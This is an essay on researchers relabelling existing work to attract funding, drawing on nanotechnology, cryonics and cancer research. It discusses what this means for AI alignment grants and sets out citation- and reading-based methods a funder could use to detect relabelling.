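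### Drexler's proposal and the chemists

Drexler set out his idea in a scientific paper in 1981 and in *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers, in 1986. He imagined machines called assemblers, small enough to take hold of single molecules and bond them in a planned order. In principle they could build almost any stable object, including more assemblers. He modelled them on the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins by joining smaller molecules in the order a gene specifies. He called the subject nanotechnology, after the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had already used the word in 1974 for very precise machining.

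Drexler and his supporters reached a wide public before anyone had done much laboratory work. Muehlhauser writes that chemists resented that an idea with no experiments behind it got more attention than their results, and that some wrongly suspected the publicity had brought in large grants. The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. He argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit where the reaction had to happen, and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

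Researchers other than Drexler had begun to use the word "nanotechnology" for their own work. According to Nanotechnology Now, by 1992 Drexler was calling his idea "molecular nanotechnology" to distinguish it from simpler research on small structures.

### The US programme and Drexler's complaint

President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) describes the initiative's subject as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials often have unusual properties. Many proteins, pigments and parts of computer chips are this size, so a chemist or an engineer could fit this description without changing what she studied.

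The breadth was politically useful. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* by Neal Lane and Thomas Kalil, who helped create the programme in the White House, presents the spending as part of a larger effort to reverse cuts in the physical sciences and engineering. *The Ennobling Unity of Science and Technology*, a study of the US Department of Energy in the 1990s, found that scientists there had considered several new ways to present materials science to suit the politics of the time, including as "nanotechnology".

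Funding for the nanotechnology programme grew quickly. The National Science Foundation (NSF) puts it at $464 million in the first year and about $40 billion in total from 2001 to 2023. But the programme has no budget of its own. Officials add up what participating agencies report spending on nanotechnology, so an agency can increase the total by counting research it already funds.

In 2003 Drexler complained that "nanotechnology" had become "little more than a marketing term" for work that scientists had been doing for decades. Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the subject, agreed that chemists, biologists and materials scientists were relabeling their research, according to *"NANO" A GIGANTIC LABEL*. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) blamed the term's broad definition, which let specialists associate unrelated research with Richard Feynman's vision of arranging atoms at will.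 He also thought these specialists played down that vision because they feared public concern about its dangers.

### How much was relabelled

Nobody seems to have measured what share of nanotechnology was older research under a new name. The budget gives a rough idea for the first year. By the government's own count, agencies had already spent about $270 million on research at this scale in 2000. If they simply continued that work, it made up

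270 ÷ 464 ≈ 58%

of the first budget. This does not make it relabelling, since some of the researchers may have called their work nanotechnology for years.

*Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* examined 21 years of nanotechnology papers and found that fewer than 10% used a word beginning with "nano" in the early 1990s, compared with nearly 80% in 2010. Most of the early papers therefore described work on very small structures without using the prefix, and many of the later ones probably described similar work in newer language. But the study counted words and did not follow individual careers, so the figures would look the same if the original researchers had kept their vocabulary and many newcomers had started new projects.

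A 2008 audit gives more direct evidence, though only for a small part of the programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal spending for Congress, looked at 119 projects that five agencies had classified as research on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology. It found that 22 of them, with about 20% of the money, were not mainly about those risks. Many of the 22 explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect hazards. The GAO attributed the problem to the reporting system, which gave agencies no suitable category for such work. A later audit found that the classification was unclear for 18% of the projects it reviewed from 2010, by which time reported spending on risk research had more than doubled (GAO).

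These audits concern how agencies classified projects, and the researchers themselves may have described their work accurately. The audits show that reading projects one by one can uncover mislabelled work that isn't visible in a budget total. They also suggest that labels can be wrong for about a fifth of projects even when nobody is trying to mislead.

### What the broad programme achieved

Defenders of the programme can point to a good deal of useful science. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013) reported that a couple of hundred nanotechnology-based medical therapies were on the market or in clinical trials. Universities and national laboratories had set up nearly 100 interdisciplinary research centres. The article also said that it was hard to tell which advances would have happened without the programme, and that researchers had become less eager to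 package their ideas as "nano". Most of the products on sale by 2015 were modest improvements, such as clearer sunscreen and stain-resistant clothing.

The physicist Richard Jones rejects the story that chemists hijacked money meant for Drexler. *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, argues that Feynman's 1959 lecture was a loose collection of ideas, with no single plan for others to betray. It adds that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and that the dispute hardly mattered elsewhere. Drexler himself had by then become enthusiastic about building structures from DNA, an approach related to much of the academic work on self-assembling molecules. Researchers who ignored his assemblers may therefore have helped develop the approach he later preferred.

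But very little of the money went to Drexler's original question. Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis around 2010 that no federal research funding had gone to his kind of nanotechnology. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had recommended some basic experiments in 2006 because it thought calculations alone could not show whether the idea would work. Keiper complained that nobody had paid for even these. A few million dollars might have shown whether assemblers were worth pursuing, and the programme was spending well over a billion dollars a year.

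Keiper also thinks Congress had Drexler's version in mind when it voted for the money. If so, funds meant for that research went to relabelled work instead. But the programme might never have existed without support from chemists, materials scientists and the agencies that funded them, in which case Drexler lost little. A funder who wants good science in general could be satisfied with the outcome, but one who wanted to know whether assemblers were possible would have done better to fund experiments on that question separately.

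### Cryonics, where nobody wanted the name

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Its advocates also sought publicity early and antagonised the scientists in the closest field, cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things. The results were worse than in nanotechnology. According to a cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed their professional society's rules to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and asked the California board that regulated funeral directors to investigate cryonics and shut it down.

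Muehlhauser suspects that these quarrels slowed both fields, but he is very uncertain how much, because the doubtful feasibility of the two ideas could explain the slow growth on its own. Established scientists had reason to reject both fields on the merits, so his evidence can't separate the two explanations.

A bad reputation may keep a field small, but it also keeps out people who would join in name only. Cryobiologists had nothing to gain by calling their work cryonics and could lose their standing by doing so. Chemists who disliked Drexler's assemblers, by contrast, could still call their work nanotechnology, because the word was popular with politicians and did not commit them to his plan.

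### Cancer money and cancer genes

American biologists were in a similar position in the 1970s. President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, at the start of the War on Cancer, and the National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $815 million in 1977. Almost anything about how cells grow, divide or respond to viruses could have some bearing on cancer, and biologists had a strong incentive to say so in their grant applications. Accounts of the period describe researchers who did this and continued with much the same experiments. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, so it is unclear how common the practice was.

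Some of this basic research turned out to be essential. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, who received cancer funding, studied a virus that causes tumours in chickens. In 1976 they and their colleagues reported that the virus's cancer-causing gene had a close relative in the DNA of healthy birds. This suggested that cancer could start when one of an animal's own genes went wrong. A funder that required every project to study human patients might have rejected this one.

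Researchers rushed into the study of such genes, called oncogenes, in the early 1980s. The sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed cancer researchers, observed laboratories and read their publications to find out why. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), she argues that people joined because the theory came with a set of standard methods. Biologists had already learned to cut DNA, copy pieces of it and use one piece to find another. A laboratory could follow these methods from a manual and get many of the materials from suppliers or colleagues. Fujimura calls the combination of theory and methods a standardised package.

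The theory was also general enough for different specialists to connect it with their own questions. For instance, a laboratory that had studied how hormones affect breast tumours could test which oncogenes were active in the same tumours. It could keep its samples, staff and main question, and add a few techniques that a graduate student could learn fairly quickly. The experiments were likely to work, journals wanted the results and funders would pay for more. Fujimura calls such problems "do-able".

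These newcomers changed their research as well as their vocabulary, running experiments they could not have run before. But most of them made a much smaller change than a physicist who becomes a biologist. The research also had practical results, such as the drug trastuzumab, which targets the product of an oncogene in some breast cancers. Fujimura's account suggests that a funder has options between complete conversion and relabelling. If alignment offered a clear theory and methods that a laboratory could learn in weeks, many researchers might add a real alignment project to the work they already do. The drawback in Fujimura's case is that a package of theory and methods that makes one approach easy to join can draw people away from approaches that lack one.

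### How researchers adapt to funders

Researchers adapt to funders even when there is no fashionable new field. In *The Art of Getting Funded* (2006), the sociologist Grit Laudel reports on interviews with experimental physicists in Germany and Australia. The physicists looked for the sources most likely to pay for what they wanted to do, fitted their proposals to those sources, and sometimes used money from one project to start another. Serrano Velarde (2018) notes similar evidence that researchers who compete for grants adapt their plans to funding programmes and tend to avoid risky projects.

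A later review, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023), sorts these responses into four kinds: researchers can try to change the funding available, change how they seek it, change how they use it, or change the content of their research. Relabelling is mainly a way of seeking funding, but if the new description also determines which experiments researchers run, the content changes too. Some of the students Marius Hobbhahn met wanted to describe their existing topics as AI safety, and a few might have ended up doing different research as a result.

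Emil Madsen and Kaare Aagaard studied how 15 of the largest funders in Denmark distributed their money. In an article reprinted in Madsen (2021), *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives*, they warn that programmes for social priorities may open up new research but may also pay for existing work "under new headings". They also cite the sociologist Jochen Gläser's argument that funders may have more influence through the topics they decline to fund than through special programmes. On that view, a researcher who can get money for her old work elsewhere has little reason to change it. A single charity that wants more alignment research cannot stop researchers from finding money elsewhere, because government agencies and companies will continue to fund other subjects.

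Stable funding might also reduce researchers' temptation to relabel their work. A scientist whose laboratory will close without a new grant next year has a stronger reason to present her work as whatever the funder wants. Laudel and Gläser (2014) also describe earlier research that linked creative work to small groups and steady support, among other conditions.

### What happens to new ideas in very large fields

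Even if every newcomer does new work, a field's growth can make that work harder to notice. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

Citations became more concentrated as fields grew. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the citations. When it produced about 100,000 a year, they received 5.7%. The list of most cited papers also changed less from year to year. In small fields, papers that reached the top typically took about nine years to get there, whereas in the largest fields papers typically got there within a year or never did. An unfamiliar idea that people need time to accept would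 therefore have a poor chance in a large field.

Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it was based on. For each paper, it is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the sources. If these are 30, 10 and 60, *D* is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. A positive score suggests that the paper has partly replaced earlier work. Their model predicts that about 49% of papers have a positive score in a field with 1,000 papers a year, 27% in a field with 10,000 and 13% in a field with 100,000.

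Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many papers rely on those that are already well known. Their results are correlations, however, and fields mostly grew during the same decades that reference lists got longer. Longer lists lower the disruption score, because later papers are then more likely to cite a paper's sources too. The growing concentration of citations does not depend on that score, so it is probably the more reliable finding.

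Alignment is still small by these standards, even counting every paper on AI safety. But many readers of alignment papers also have to keep up with machine learning, one of the largest fields in science. Relabelled papers would add to their reading, since they have to open a paper before they can tell that it offers nothing new on alignment.

### When relabelling is common

Relabelling is easiest when a field's definition covers nearly everything its neighbours do, as "between 1 and 100 nanometres" did for nanotechnology and "relevant to cancer" did for cancer research. A precise task leaves less room for relabelling. A group that enters the protein-folding contest CASP has to submit predicted shapes for particular proteins, and someone who claims a faster way to factor numbers has to use it to factor some. COVID-19 research drew in people from nearly every field, but even its definition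 required a paper to have something to do with the disease.

Researchers have a reason to adopt a field's name when it brings money and respectability. Nanotechnology and cancer research had large new budgets and political support, while cryonics had neither. Until quite recently alignment was closer to cryonics, and most academics would have gained little by claiming to work on it. As the stigma fades and the grants get larger, it should become easier to recruit people to alignment but harder to tell who has changed their research, partly because the name is already loose enough to cover training a chatbot to be polite.

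Reviewers probably matter too, though we can't isolate their effect in any of these cases. An experienced chemist on a nanotechnology panel can tell good chemistry from bad, but she has no particular reason to reject good chemistry that won't help to build an assembler. Reviewers from the new field are more likely to notice that it won't help, but they can have conflicts of interest. In 1974 a committee led by the biologist Norton Zinder criticised the National Cancer Institute's programme on cancer viruses for giving contracts to a small circle of people who also helped to run it. A mixed panel could avoid both problems by having specialists in the old discipline judge the quality of the work and specialists in the new field judge whether it addresses the new field's problem.

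Funders' incentives can make relabelling worse. An agency that wants to report a large programme, or a charity that wants to show how many academics it has recruited, may not look closely at what those researchers were doing before. In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, on Soft Machines, Jones recalls being asked what nanoscientists would do if the funding ran out and the label became a handicap. He admits his first thought was that they would simply find a new one.

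### How a funder could detect it

The obvious method is to compare what grantees published before and after an award. Mancuso and Broström did this on a large scale in the Swedish study of targeted calls, using records of 1,234 applications from 931 people. About 12% of the applications won. Their program gave more weight to rare words, as Myers's formula does, and then grouped words that tend to appear together into 200 topics. It compared the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers with the text of the call, for each of the five years before and after the call.

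Applicants moved 12.3% of a standard deviation further towards the topic than similar scientists who did not apply. If similarity to the call follows a bell curve, this would move a scientist from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Unsuccessful applicants moved nearly as far, by 11.6%.

But relabelling also changes the words that this method measures. Applicants who had just written a proposal in the funder's terms might have kept using those terms in their papers, whether or not they won. That would produce the same result as a real change of subject among both winners and losers, so the Swedish figures cannot show how much of the movement was relabelling.

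References are harder to change without changing the research. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions*, grouped papers by the citations between them rather than by vocabulary, and compared each grantee's topics before, during and after the grant. A paper with a new title that cites the same work as before would probably stay in the same group. The small shift they found during thematic grants is better evidence of a real change than a shift in vocabulary would be, although the grantees' research did not become more varied.

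A funder could use both kinds of measure together. The table gives invented figures for three researchers. The first measure compares the wording of their papers with that of the call, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is their average pivot size, which depends on the journals they cite.

| Similarity to the call, before and after | Average pivot size, before and after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
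| 0.2, then 0.6 | 0.4, then 0.4 | She changed her vocabulary and little else |
| 0.2, then 0.6 | 0.4, then 0.8 | She changed subject |
| 0.6, then 0.6 | 0.4, then 0.4 | She was already working on the topic |

The first explanation could still be unfair. A complexity theorist who proves a theorem about debate may cite the same journals as before because reframing the problem let her use what she already knew. Her theorem could still be new and directly useful to alignment. We can use citation data to find papers that deserve a closer look, but someone has to read them to judge whether the work is new and useful.

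A reader can test for relabelling by crossing out every sentence that mentions the new field. If the theorem, the experiment and the data would have been the same without that field, the paper is probably relabelled. If the theorem makes sense only as an answer to a question about debate, the theorist has changed her research, even though her methods are the same. Two or more people could judge each paper without knowing who won a grant.

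Reading is also practical for small programmes, where statistics may not help much. Suppose a funder compares the 60 projects that won money from the Alignment Project with the 41 shortlisted teams that didn't. If the standard deviation of the changes in similarity is 1, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(1 ÷ 60 + 1 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.20.

A gap of less than about 0.4 could easily be due to chance, so the comparison would detect only large effects. But a few specialists could read three papers from each team, about 300 in all, within weeks. Larger comparisons need several funders to share their records. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* combines data from Swiss, Norwegian and Danish funders on more than 10,000 targeted grants and 80,000 others.

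A funder should save applicants' earlier papers and original proposals before announcing an award, and should look at their papers again a few years after the money ends. By then, relabelled papers may have lost the new vocabulary, while their references stayed much the same throughout. The funder would also be wise to avoid telling applicants which measure will decide whether they get more money. A researcher who knows that the funder counts references can add a dozen citations to her introduction as easily as a paragraph on AI safety.
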